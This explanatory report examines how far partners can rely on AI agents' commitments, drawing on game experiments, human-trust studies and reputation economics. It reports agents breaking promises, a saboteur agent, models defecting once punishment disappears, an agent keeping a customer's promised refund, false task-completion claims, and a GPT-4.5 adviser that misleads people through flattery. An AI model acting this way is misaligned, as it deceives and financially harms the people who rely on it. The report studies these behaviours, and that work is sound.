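The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth project, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of their assessments. They accepted 15 to 28 per cent of its proposals, compared with 48 to 60 per cent of honest agents' proposals.

Even so, having the scores did not significantly increase the number of deals. Every project had a possible deal that was good enough for all four honest agents, who could have passed it without the saboteur. But honest agents often expected the saboteur to vote "no", concluded that the deal would fail, and voted against it themselves. Others trusted the agent making the proposal but held out for better terms.

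Telling agents how to use the scores helped Grok but made little difference to Gemini, whose scores were more accurate. In the setting with one hard bargainer among the honest agents, Grok reached a deal in 45.5 per cent of negotiations without scores, and in 68.5 per cent with scores and instructions under the two best scoring methods. Sarker and colleagues also gave Grok agents the scores that earlier Grok agents had formed without instructions. In the same setting, adding instructions to these old scores raised the share of deals by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so the old scores had already identified which agents to distrust.

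Agents also distrusted some honest ones. Under one scoring method, when Gemini voted on a proposal from an agent it distrusted, that agent was usually an honest one that drove a hard bargain. Tough negotiators and saboteurs both reject many offers, so their records look alike. The agents also under-reported bad behaviour. When Sarker and colleagues asked for counts of good and bad signs, the agents reported far fewer bad signs about the saboteur than good ones about everybody else. Buyers on eBay similarly leave out complaints.

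### From one strike to several

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. After the other player had defected (exploited it) once, GPT-4 defected in every later round. If two agents with this rule each defected by accident in 2 per cent of rounds, the first accident would come after about 25 rounds on average, and they would never cooperate again. Giving GPT-4 more information about the other player, or asking it to predict that player's move before choosing its own, could change its behaviour.

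*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that its three models, including Llama 3, rarely defected first in the same game. This makes the agent itself less likely to cause accidents, but doesn't settle how it should respond when a partner defects.

*CoopEval* tested newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. When partners changed every round and each agent could look up its partner's recent moves, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected. They also preferred newcomers to partners that had just cooperated, so an agent has only a weak reason to build a good record under these conditions.

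The study compared several ways of supporting cooperation in four games, including a version of the trust game. In that game, a player that trusts its partner gets 10 if the partner honours that trust and 0 if the partner exploits it. If neither cooperates, both get 4. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 per cent is what the players would earn if nobody cooperated and 100 per cent is what they would earn if everybody did.

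| Arrangement | All four games | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 7 per cent | 9 per cent |
| New partners, with their own recent records | 32 per cent | 67 per cent |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 23 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Same partners every round | 59 per cent | 89 per cent |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70 per cent | 81 per cent |
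| Contracts with enforced payments | 80 per cent | 78 per cent |

In theory, repeated play, mediators, contracts and detailed public records can all support full cooperation in these games, so the differences in results come from how the models play. More information about other agents' pasts made the models less cooperative, perhaps because they handle long histories badly. Contracts worked best across all four games because they change what each player earns from its next move, so no one has to interpret a record. In the trust game, which is closest to the shop and its supplier, repeated play with the same partner worked slightly better than contracts.

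Replacing the less successful models with more successful ones raised cooperation to at least 99 per cent in games with repeated play, mediators or contracts, but lowered it even further in one-off games. Competition between agents can therefore raise or lower cooperation, depending on whether agents benefit from keeping their promises.

Agents from different companies also respond differently when the threat of punishment disappears. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5 per cent of its decisions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5 per cent. Google's newest models cooperated in repeated games until nobody could punish them, then all defected. Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, when a purely self-interested player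 would always defect.

A partner watching the earlier rounds would prefer the Google models, but their record in those rounds wouldn't help it predict what they would do in the last round. Darknet vendors planning an exit scam likewise have good ratings until they stop shipping. The company's name doesn't reliably predict how its later models will behave either. Cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

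### Buyers who can stay away

In these games, agents usually have to keep playing with partners they distrust, whereas real buyers can go to another seller. Economists study this choice in markets for services such as car repair, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. The seller can do too little work, or do a cheap repair and charge for an expensive one.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies a market in which four expert agents compete for four customers. A customer gets 10 minus the price if the expert solves its problem, loses the price if the expert doesn't, and gets 1.6 if it stays out of the market. At a price of 5, a customer does as well on average by hiring an expert as by staying out when 34 per cent of repairs fail. At a price of 8, that break-even rate is only 4 per cent, because even a successful repair leaves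 the customer 0.4 better off than staying out.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), every AI customer went to an expert when experts had to solve the problem but could still overcharge. This did not happen in the two settings without this obligation. Experts with the obligation charged close to 8 for the expensive treatment, when competition should have brought the price down to 5. They always overcharged customers with small problems, except when the researchers had instructed them to dislike unequal outcomes.

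So customers kept coming although the experts misled them about the bill at every opportunity. Customers could rely on the repair, and with the payoffs given above, a customer that pays 8 for a solved problem keeps 2, which is more than the 1.6 it gets by not buying. Overcharging has no break-even rate here, because even a customer that expects it every time should buy.

### Would relying on these agents have paid?

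Of the 18 breach rates in *When Agents Lie*, only Claude's rate of zero in the joint-work game is below the 10 per cent that the shop's supplier can tolerate. Fourteen are below the software vendor's limit of 80 per cent. But a broken announcement in a game differs from an unpaid invoice, so a better comparison would use what relying on the promises was worth in the games themselves.

In the volunteering game, an agent that volunteers always gets 0. If it relies on another agent to volunteer, it gains 1 if one does and loses 5 if none does, so relying on others breaks even when the chance that nobody volunteers is one in six. GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of −0.73 per round, Claude agents −1.39 and Llama agents −0.38, all less than the 0 they would have earned by volunteering every time.

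The first round was the worst for Claude and Llama. About 98 per cent of the Llama agents and 60 per cent of the Claude agents promised to volunteer, but none of them did. The Llama agents then adjusted and earned slightly more than 0 in most later rounds, while the Claude agents kept losing.

In the joint-work game, an agent that makes the full effort earns 5 if the other four do too, but loses 10 if one of them does nothing. An agent that makes no effort gets 0. Full effort therefore breaks even when there is a one in three chance that one of the others does nothing, so each of those four can break about 9.6 per cent of its promises before making no effort becomes the better choice. The limit is higher if the agents that break their promises only work a little less than they said.

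Claude agents broke no promises and earned the full 5.00 in every round. GPT-5.2 agents broke 57 per cent of their promises in the first round and between 1 and 19 per cent after that, but their payoffs stayed below 1.00 until the end. They seem to have settled on promising little effort and then making it. Early breaches may have caused this, or GPT-5.2 may be more cautious about joint work. A comparison between models can't separate these explanations.

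Agents have also broken promises to simulated customers. In an Andon Labs test in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was running a vending-machine business when it promised a customer a refund and then chose not to send it. Keeping the money was profitable because the customer could not make the agent pay.

Agents probably break their word far less often in ordinary use than in these games, because most tasks give them little to gain from deception. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 2.1 per cent of the model's answers that used reasoning in typical ChatGPT conversations, down from 4.8 per cent for its earlier model o3. Such deception includes saying that a task is finished when it isn't. If 2.1 per cent of an agent's reports of finished work were false, the supplier with a 10 per cent limit could rely on them. But a twenty-step job in which each step depends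 on such a report would succeed only about 65 per cent of the time, if the false reports were independent.

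## How do people respond when an AI agent breaks its word?

In one large experiment, people cooperated more with AI agents that sometimes broke promises than with agents that never did. This doesn't necessarily mean that an agent should break a promise now and then, because people trusted the perfectly reliable agents most and took advantage of them.

### Agents that never broke a promise

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies the machine penalty, which is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. In the experiment, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Each player sent two messages to their partner, then both chose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did.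 If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other earned 80.

Some students played each other, and the rest played agents running GPT-4. "Cooperative" agents were told to care about their partner's payoff as well as their own, and "selfish" agents were told to care only about their own. "Fair" agents were told to value fairness and their partner's interests but to put their own interests first. No agent was told to make or break promises. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for the half of the students who knew whether they were playing people or machines.

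Experts in game theory read the messages and judged whether the players had agreed to cooperate. The table uses figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*.

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement | Agreements the partner broke | Agreements the student broke | Partner's trustworthiness (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 75.5 per cent | 45.2 per cent | 45.2 per cent | −0.6 |
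| Fair agent | 87.5 per cent | 9.6 per cent | 56.8 per cent | 1.5 |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1 per cent | 0 per cent | 68.2 per cent | 2.4 |
| Selfish agent | 79.7 per cent | 71.7 per cent | 79.2 per cent | −1.4 |

Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other students. The rate was 3.8 percentage points higher with other students, which could easily be chance, though the data don't rule out a gap of 13 points. Students cooperated 13.1 points less often with cooperative agents than with fair ones, and the rate with selfish agents was a further 9.7 points lower.

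The fair agents had to be much more reliable than people to get this treatment. They broke fewer than a tenth of their agreements, while students broke almost half of those they made with each other. Students still broke more agreements with fair agents than with fellow students. Overall cooperation with fair agents was close to that between students, partly because more of the conversations with fair agents ended in an agreement.

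In this game, a player who expects the other to cooperate can earn 80 instead of 70 by defecting, with no later penalty because partners change every round. A student who fully believes an agent's promise can therefore cheat safely. The cooperative agents scored highest for trustworthiness, and students broke more than two-thirds of their agreements with them. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people expect a machine to cooperate as much as a person would, but feel less guilt about exploiting it.

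Another explanation from Wang and colleagues is that fair agents behave more like people, generally cooperating but ready to stop if they expect nothing in return, so students may apply the same norms as they would with a person. Students who had met fair agents did give the highest estimates of how often other students cooperated. Those who had met cooperative agents were divided over whether others would return the favour or exploit it.

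Most of the fair agents' breaches don't look like planned deception either. Experts who read the agents' reasoning found that the agents usually broke agreements to avoid risk or an unequal result. The experts saw little sign that the agents meant to exploit a trusting partner.

### Is 18 per cent the best breach rate?

Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relationship between each student's cooperation and the breach rate of the agents that student had met. If x is the breach rate, the curve is

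2.87x − 9.65x² + 5.96x³,

where zero is the level of cooperation with agents that never broke a promise. Its slope is 2.87 − 19.30x + 17.88x², which is positive until x reaches about 0.18. The curve then falls, and it returns to zero at about 0.39. Taken literally, people cooperate most with agents that break 18 per cent of their promises, and an agent has to break more than 39 per cent before it does worse than a perfectly reliable one. The first version of the work, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), gives "more than 50%" as an example of breaches frequent enough to reduce cooperation.

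These figures assume that x is the plain breach rate, which fits the published description of the curve's shape. The curve is probably in log-odds, the usual scale for modelling a rate. It can't be in percentage points of cooperation, because it would then show a drop of 89 points at a breach rate of 90 per cent, far more than there was to lose.

On that scale, the benefit of breaking promises is small. If students cooperated in 30 per cent of rounds with agents that never broke a promise, they would cooperate in about 35 per cent at the breach rate where cooperation peaks, and in 34 per cent at the fair agents' average breach rate. The actual gap between fair and cooperative agents was 13 points. By this estimate, breaches account for about a third of that gap, and the rest probably comes from other differences in the agents or the students.

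The position of the peak is also very uncertain. If the first coefficient is one standard error lower and the other two are unchanged, the curve peaks at 9 per cent and returns to zero at 19 per cent. Wang and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve for the students who didn't know whether their partners were human. That curve peaks at about 11 per cent and returns to zero at about 25 per cent. Those students cooperated only 4 points more with fair agents than with cooperative ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

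The agents' breach rates weren't randomly assigned, so even a precise curve would show only an association. An agent's breach rate came with its persona, which also affected what it wrote and how often it reached an agreement. The students also differed. Among those who knew what their partners were, students with fair agents were in Xi'an and students with the other agents were in Kunming. One of the two Xi'an groups averaged 25 years old, compared with 20 to 22 in Kunming. Among students who didn't know, those with fair agents were again in Xi'an and those with the other agents were in Taiyuan.

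The changing partners also limit the result, because no student could watch one agent break a promise and then decide whether to rely on it again, which is the decision a supplier faces. A better test would keep the persona and messages the same, vary only the breach rate, and pair each person with one agent for the whole game.

Even if an 18 per cent breach rate did produce the most cooperation, it wouldn't be safe for partners. The shop's supplier, which breaks even at 10 per cent, would lose an average of $800 per order. If a few breaches made suppliers more willing to ship to the shop, those suppliers would lose more money.

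### Slow to learn from a machine's failures

*Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) came closer to the supplier's situation. In the study, 148 people played 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners, some labelled human and others AI. In each round, they chose whether to invest with the partner. A computer program controlled all the partners and gave each a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of returning an investment. Participants didn't know these rates, and partners with the same rate behaved the same way whatever their label.

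People at first invested equally often with human and AI partners, but over the rounds they invested more with the AI. The difference came from how they responded to losses. After a partner kept their money, they were less likely to stop investing if the partner was labeled as AI, while after a successful investment the label made no difference. They also withdrew from human partners faster when the return rate was lower, but the return rate had no significant effect on how investment with AI partners changed over time.

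Tan and colleagues explain this with a model in which people keep an estimate of each partner and move it part of the way towards each new result. The learning rate is the fraction of the way they move it. People had a lower learning rate for losses from AI partners than from human partners, but about the same rate for gains from either.

This kind of learning can leave people permanently too trusting. Suppose an investor estimates the chance that a partner will return an investment. The estimate moves 30 per cent of the way towards 100 per cent after each return, but only 10 per cent of the way towards zero after each loss. If the partner returns a quarter of investments, the estimate settles at around 50 per cent, twice the true rate, even though the investor sees every loss. With equal learning rates, it would settle at around 25 per cent.

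How much an investor loses by staying with an unreliable partner depends on the payoffs. If a returned investment doubles the stake, an investor who stays with the partner that returns it 25 per cent of the time loses half of each stake on average. But Tan and colleagues also found that people's choices followed their estimates less closely with AI partners, so some of the extra investment may have come from curiosity about the machine rather than trust in it. A partner in a trust game may also keep the money without having promised to return it, and people might have been less forgiving if the partner had broken an explicit promise.

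### After one conversation

Talking to an agent can make people much more willing to cooperate with it. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people in Britain play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing with the same partner. Participants cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds when they couldn't talk to it, and in 84 per cent when they could chat once before the game. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85 per cent. The group without chat played at a different laboratory from the other two AI groups, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

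Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, whereas the students in Wang and colleagues' Chinese experiment broke more than half of their agreements with AI agents. Promises were kept more often here because players met the same partner repeatedly, which Wang and colleagues' students never did, and could lose more points by cheating than they gained. A player who defected on a cooperating partner earned 37 points instead of 30. If the partner then stopped cooperating, the player earned 17 instead of 30 in each later round. With four more rounds to come on average, a player who cheated gained 7 points and risked losing 52.

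GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to a breach, but it does suggest that they may be badly prepared for one. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which simple strategy best described each participant's play. When people could chat before every round, about 40 per cent of those facing the AI seemed to cooperate whatever it did, compared with 15 per cent of those facing a person. The most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move), but nobody seemed to use it against the AI. These estimates are uncertain because someone who has never been cheated plays the same way whether or not they would retaliate.

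When a partner defected after being threatened with punishment, participants carried out the threat only about half the time. That was probably enough to deter defection in this game, since half of 52 is still far more than 7, but it wouldn't stop the shop from cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shop gains $10,000 by cheating and risks losing future orders worth $18,000. If the supplier leaves only half the time, the shop's expected loss is $9,000, so it does better to cheat.

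### An adviser that is always wrong

Players in these games see the result of every round, but someone who asks an agent for information often never finds out whether the answer was true. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes.

American undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions, mainly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser running GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. On the first four, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

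The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. The first two rows come from separate experiments, in which the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. The other two rows come from a third experiment, in which it was one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent.

| Last question | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
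|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Sure and correct, with feedback | 67 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Sure and correct, no feedback | 38 per cent | 48 per cent |

Without feedback, four wrong answers did the adviser no measurable harm. It did slightly better than the honest adviser in the last row, though that difference could be due to chance.

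Feedback made people more careful, but not careful enough. If they had started by treating every error rate for the adviser as equally likely, four errors out of four would have put the chance of another at 83 per cent. There were only two possible answers, so they should then have picked the one the adviser argued against. But 61 per cent of the unsure participants accepted its answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

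People could recognise some false claims without help. In their first conversation, before the adviser had any record, they accepted 84 per cent of its true answers and 57 per cent of its false ones when it disagreed with them on questions they felt sure about. When they were unsure, its false answers were as persuasive as its true ones. This is a serious weakness, because people mostly ask for advice about things they don't know.

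Part of the problem was how well the adviser argued. In the third experiment, 42 per cent of participants who had a conversation with the adviser accepted its final, false claim, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw only a single line naming the answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success.

People's trust in the adviser was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback showed that the adviser was wrong. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and to trust the adviser more as it proved itself. In a fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human ones 65 per cent. People may therefore rely on a new agent before it has a good record, whether or not the statistics justify doing so.

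Participants also couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had received feedback on the always-wrong adviser gave 5.7 to the explanation that it had made mistakes and 5.9 to the true explanation, that it had instructions to mislead them. A person with $9,000 at stake might investigate more carefully than a student answering a physics question, but would often have no better evidence about the agent's intentions.

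### Believed for too long

Partners can therefore keep relying on an agent's commitments for too long. They should leave when the agent's actual breach rate passes the break-even rate, but they leave only when their estimate of the breach rate does. Between those two points, they lose money on average on each promise they accept.

A partner that reads every record correctly can still lose money this way if the records are out of date, as the darknet buyers did when they kept paying a vendor that had stopped shipping. If the supplier ships the shop an order every Monday on 30-day terms, and the shop decides one Monday to stop paying for new orders, the supplier will send five orders, at a cost of $45,000, before the first missed payment is due.

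The delay can be longer if the partner has to look for breaches. Suppose an inspection agent begins to falsify 30 per cent of its reports, and a buyer checks one report in ten at random. Each report then has a 3 per cent chance of being caught as false, so the buyer will receive about 33 reports on average, about ten of them false, by the time it catches one. If the buyer then learns as slowly as the investors in Tan and colleagues' study did, it will go on accepting reports for some time.

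### When trust doesn't come back

Other experiments have found people much less forgiving. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied it, explained it or promised to do better. None of these fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after repeated mistakes, and denials worked worst.

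This doesn't necessarily contradict Tan and colleagues. Esterwood and Robert asked people what they thought of the robot, while Tan and colleagues observed what people did with their money. Opinions and behavior can differ a lot. Wang and colleagues' students, for example, gave their highest trustworthiness ratings to agents they had often cheated. Someone may think less of an agent but keep using it because it is still worth the risk, or because leaving is too much trouble.

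How people explain a breach may matter more. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) studied how trust recovers between people. If a partner had behaved badly without deceiving them, a run of trustworthy actions could restore trust, and a promise to change sped this up. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and consistent good behaviour.

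The damage from deception depends on people recognising it. In *Promises and Lies*, deceived players could compare what their partner had said with what the partner then did. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study saw only wrong answers, which an honest but ignorant adviser could also have given. If people treat every AI failure as a possible mistake, they will forgive a deceptive agent as readily as a careless one. That could change suddenly if they learned from a log or a written plan that the agent had meant to break its promise all along. They would then see breaches that had seemed forgivable as lies, and the agent might never regain their trust, even if its operator fixed the fault the same day.

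This is partly a guess, because none of the experiments with language models showed people such evidence while they were still dealing with the agent. Participants also couldn't switch to a competitor, and an experiment that keeps people for 20 rounds can't measure how many would have left earlier. On eBay, buyers often said nothing about a bad purchase and simply didn't come back.

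## Whose reputation suffers when agents can be copied, updated or renamed?

A supplier that has lost $9,000 to a shop's agent can refuse to deal with that agent again. But if it identifies the agent only by the name on the unpaid invoice, the agent can return under a new name. If the supplier instead blames every copy of the same model, it may turn away other shops that use the model and would have paid.

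### When the whole group gets the blame

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) explains how a group can stay distrusted long after the members who cheated have left. In the model, set out earlier in a working paper (Tirole, 1993), partners know how the group behaves on average but often don't see what an individual member has done.

Suppose half the agents in a market always keep their promises, 5 per cent always break them, and the other 45 per cent are opportunists that do whatever benefits them most. Each round, a tenth of the agents leave and new ones in the same proportions take their place. If an agent has ever cheated, a partner dealing with it has a 50 per cent chance of finding out. Partners trust an agent only if they think it is less than 10 per cent likely to cheat, and otherwise give it less valuable work. Being trusted is worth 10 a round to an opportunist, cheating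 brings it 2, and its discount factor is 0.9.

While the opportunists stay honest, only about 3 per cent of the agents with no known breach are cheats. Partners therefore trust these agents, and the opportunists stay honest to keep that trust. Then, for a single round, the gain from cheating is so large that every opportunist cheats. In the next round, 30 per cent of the agents with no known breach are cheats, so partners stop trusting any agent. The opportunists have no reason to reform, because in this version of the model a partner is as likely to discover one past breach as several.

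If all the new opportunists behaved well, then from the twelfth round partners could again trust agents with no known breach. But a newcomer can't prove that it arrived after the scandal. It would have to behave well for 11 rounds before anybody trusted it, so it does better by cheating from the start. Later newcomers make the same choice, and the share of cheats settles at about 35 per cent. Partners still trust nobody after 44 rounds, even though fewer than 1 per cent of the agents from the time of the scandal are left.

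A crackdown that stops all cheating for one round fails for the same reason. The next newcomers still face a long wait. Tirole also applies the model to companies. If customers see only a firm's average quality, a firm that has let standards slip may have to fire its whole workforce, including the honest workers, to recover. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be to retire a model.

The trap depends on partners not knowing when an agent arrived. If partners could verify a new model's release date, they could judge that model separately from the ones that cheated.

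Copies of a model also have more in common than Tirole's agents, who differ in character. The copies have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. One copy's breach is therefore often good evidence about the others, unless something other than the model caused it. For example, if a copy missed payments because its shop forgot to install a scheduler, that isn't evidence about copies in other shops.

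### Blaming all AIs for one

People seem to generalise from one AI to others even without being told that the AIs share a model. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted its coworkers' work. In the other, it followed the rules and installed ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant, and assistants of its kind in general, were to do various immoral things.

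| Who participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 |
| Chatbots in general | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 |

The sabotage damaged the reputations of both chatbots and human assistants in general. The rating, where higher is worse, rose by 1.19 points for chatbots and 0.82 for human assistants, but the difference between these increases could be due to chance.

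A second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans. The AI's misconduct still counted against AIs in general, but the human's no longer counted against humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans because AIs are outsiders. The experiment changed the name, the groups and the questions at once, so it can't show which change removed the effect for humans. It also measured opinions about a fictional assistant, not what people did.

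An honest developer can therefore lose customers because of a competitor's breach, as other advisers did after Madoff's fraud. A breach by one model is much better evidence about its copies than about AIs in general, so a partner's usual instinct to distrust all AIs after one breach is too broad.

### Fifty copies and one bad day

If copies fail together, an average breach rate can hide most of the risk. Suppose the supplier ships to 50 shops a day, all using the same model. It gains $1,000 on each paid order and loses $9,000 on each unpaid one, and the agents break 1 per cent of their promises. If they do so independently, the supplier loses money on about one day in 90,000. If they all fail together on one day in a hundred, it loses $450,000 on that day. Its average profit is $45,000 a day in both cases.

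Real copies probably fall somewhere in between. Let q be the breach rate and ρ the correlation between two copies' breaches on the same day, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that the copies always fail together. Once one copy has broken a promise, the chance that another given copy does so that day is

q + ρ(1 − q).

With q at 1 per cent and ρ at 0.05, this chance is about 6 per cent, so the supplier should keep shipping to the other 49 shops. If ρ is above about 0.09, the chance exceeds the supplier's 10 per cent limit, and it should stop shipping to all of them. The average breach rate is the same in both cases, so the supplier can't use it to decide whether to keep shipping.

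Correlation also makes a long record less informative. For estimating the breach rate, n promises made on the same day provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.05, a thousand promises are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and adding copies cannot raise that number above 20. The supplier learns more by watching a few copies over many days.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

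The threat of losing its reputation deters an agent from breaking commitments only if the agent can't easily change its name. In *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study what happens when anyone can freely take a new name. Partners can't tell an honest newcomer from a cheat who has returned under a new name, so if they treat newcomers well, cheats escape the consequences. Partners can keep people honest by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment until they have built up a record.

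In the shop's case, cheating on one order brings in $10,000 more than paying, each honest order earns $2,000, and the discount factor is 0.9. If suppliers refuse the first k orders from any new name, a shop that cheats and renames itself loses

$2,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵏ).

This exceeds $10,000 only when k is at least 8. Every new shop, even one that would never have cheated, therefore has to sit out eight orders. For an honest newcomer, the wait cuts the value of its future business from $20,000 to about $8,600.

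Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay dues. Their proof covers a large population of players who meet at random, have finite lives, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. A kinder rule, such as trusting newcomers until one of them cheats and then distrusting them all, could work if nobody ever made a mistake, but with many agents, somebody soon would. The burden on newcomers comes from letting people shed their records, even if most of them are honest.

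### When a better reputation is more tempting

Dues give an agent something to lose by changing its name, but clients also entrust more money to an agent with a good reputation, which gives it more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models both effects. In each round, an agent either works honestly for a fee or takes what it can of the money its clients have entrusted to it. An agent that steals then starts again with a poor reputation or a new name.

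In slightly simplified notation, cheating pays more than honest work in the current round if

[θ − f − s(1 − a)] × v(F, M) > r.

The symbols mean the following:

- F is the level of the agent's reputation, from 0 to 1, or how good its ratings are.
- M is the depth of its reputation, also from 0 to 1, or how much evidence supports those ratings.
- v(F, M) is the value that clients entrust to the agent, which rises with both.
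- θ is the share of that value it can take by cheating.
- f is the share it earns in fees by working honestly.
- s is its stake, as a share of the value entrusted to it. It loses this deposit if it cheats.
- a is what an honest agent gives up in each round by having a dollar tied up in the stake.
- r is the cost of starting again.

The condition leaves out the cost of doing good work, which would make cheating more attractive still.

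In the paper's illustrative baseline, the agent can take 70 per cent of the money, earns 6 per cent in fees, and is entrusted with a sum proportional to the square root of F × M. If the largest possible sum is $100,000, starting again costs $5,000 in the baseline. An agent with an F of 0.9 but an M of 0.1 is entrusted with $30,000. With the same ratings and an M of 0.9, it is entrusted with $90,000. The table shows how much more the agent earns this round by cheating than by working honestly, if a is 3 per cent.

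| Reputation (F, M) | Value entrusted | No stake | 30 per cent stake | 60 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01 | $1,000 | −$4,360 | −$4,651 | −$4,942 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | $10,000 | $1,400 | −$1,510 | −$4,420 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | $30,000 | $14,200 | $5,470 | −$3,260 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | $90,000 | $52,600 | $26,410 | $220 |

Without a stake, a complete newcomer would lose money by cheating, and the agent with the best record would gain the most. A stake of about 61 per cent would remove the immediate gain from cheating at every level of reputation.

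This calculation ignores the future fees that the agent gives up by cheating, which also grow with its reputation. When reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, Gatta and colleagues find that a better reputation raises the temptation if θ is greater than f/(1 − β), the value of earning the fee for ever, where β is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, the future fees are worth 60 per cent of the money entrusted to the agent, less than the 70 per cent it can take. By their formula, the agent would then cheat once clients entrust it with more than about $45,000. At 0.95, the future fees are worth 120 per cent of the money entrusted, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable.

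Those fees already give the agent much of its incentive to stay honest, so the stake can be far smaller than the table suggests. At a discount factor of 0.9, the same formula implies that a stake of about 8 per cent is enough to keep the agent honest at every level of reputation. A larger stake makes honest business less profitable, which gives the agent less reason to do good work.

Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally more attractive when the agent can keep its old name and part of its reputation than when it has to start from nothing, so renaming isn't always the worst outcome for clients. An agent can keep both if clients don't learn of the breach, or if one bad rating barely lowers a long record.

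The figures are illustrative, but they explain why exit scams tend to come from sellers with excellent ratings. The results also depend heavily on r. If agents could start again without any loss, even the newcomer in the first row would gain by cheating this round, unless its stake exceeded about 66 per cent.

### A permanent number with a changeable owner

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that anybody can write to for a fee). It proposes one registry for agents' identities, another for feedback on their work and a third for independent checks of that work. The first two went live in January 2026.

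The identity registry gives each agent a token with a permanent number. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification, whoever holds the token owns the agent and can transfer it to somebody else. The number and its ratings stay the same after a transfer, but the new owner may have had no part in earning the ratings. The registry therefore provides only a protocol identity, which Gatta and colleagues distinguish from an economic identity, meaning a person or company that partners can hold responsible.

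*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours. They belonged to 394 wallets, and the ten largest owners held 51.4 per cent of them. In roughly the first two weeks, 1,816 of the agents changed owners at least once.

Some of these transfers are handovers from a platform to its users, not sales of a reputation. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the registry on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to May 2026, and found platforms that register agents in bulk for their users. One account had passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 agents in this way. But a partner that sees only the number can't tell a handover from a sale, and one person can hold as many wallets as they like.

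Cheap names also make it easy to invent a good record. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by using another wallet. Xiong and colleagues found that submitting a rating typically cost 0.3 to 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain, and that a single top rating was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a task.

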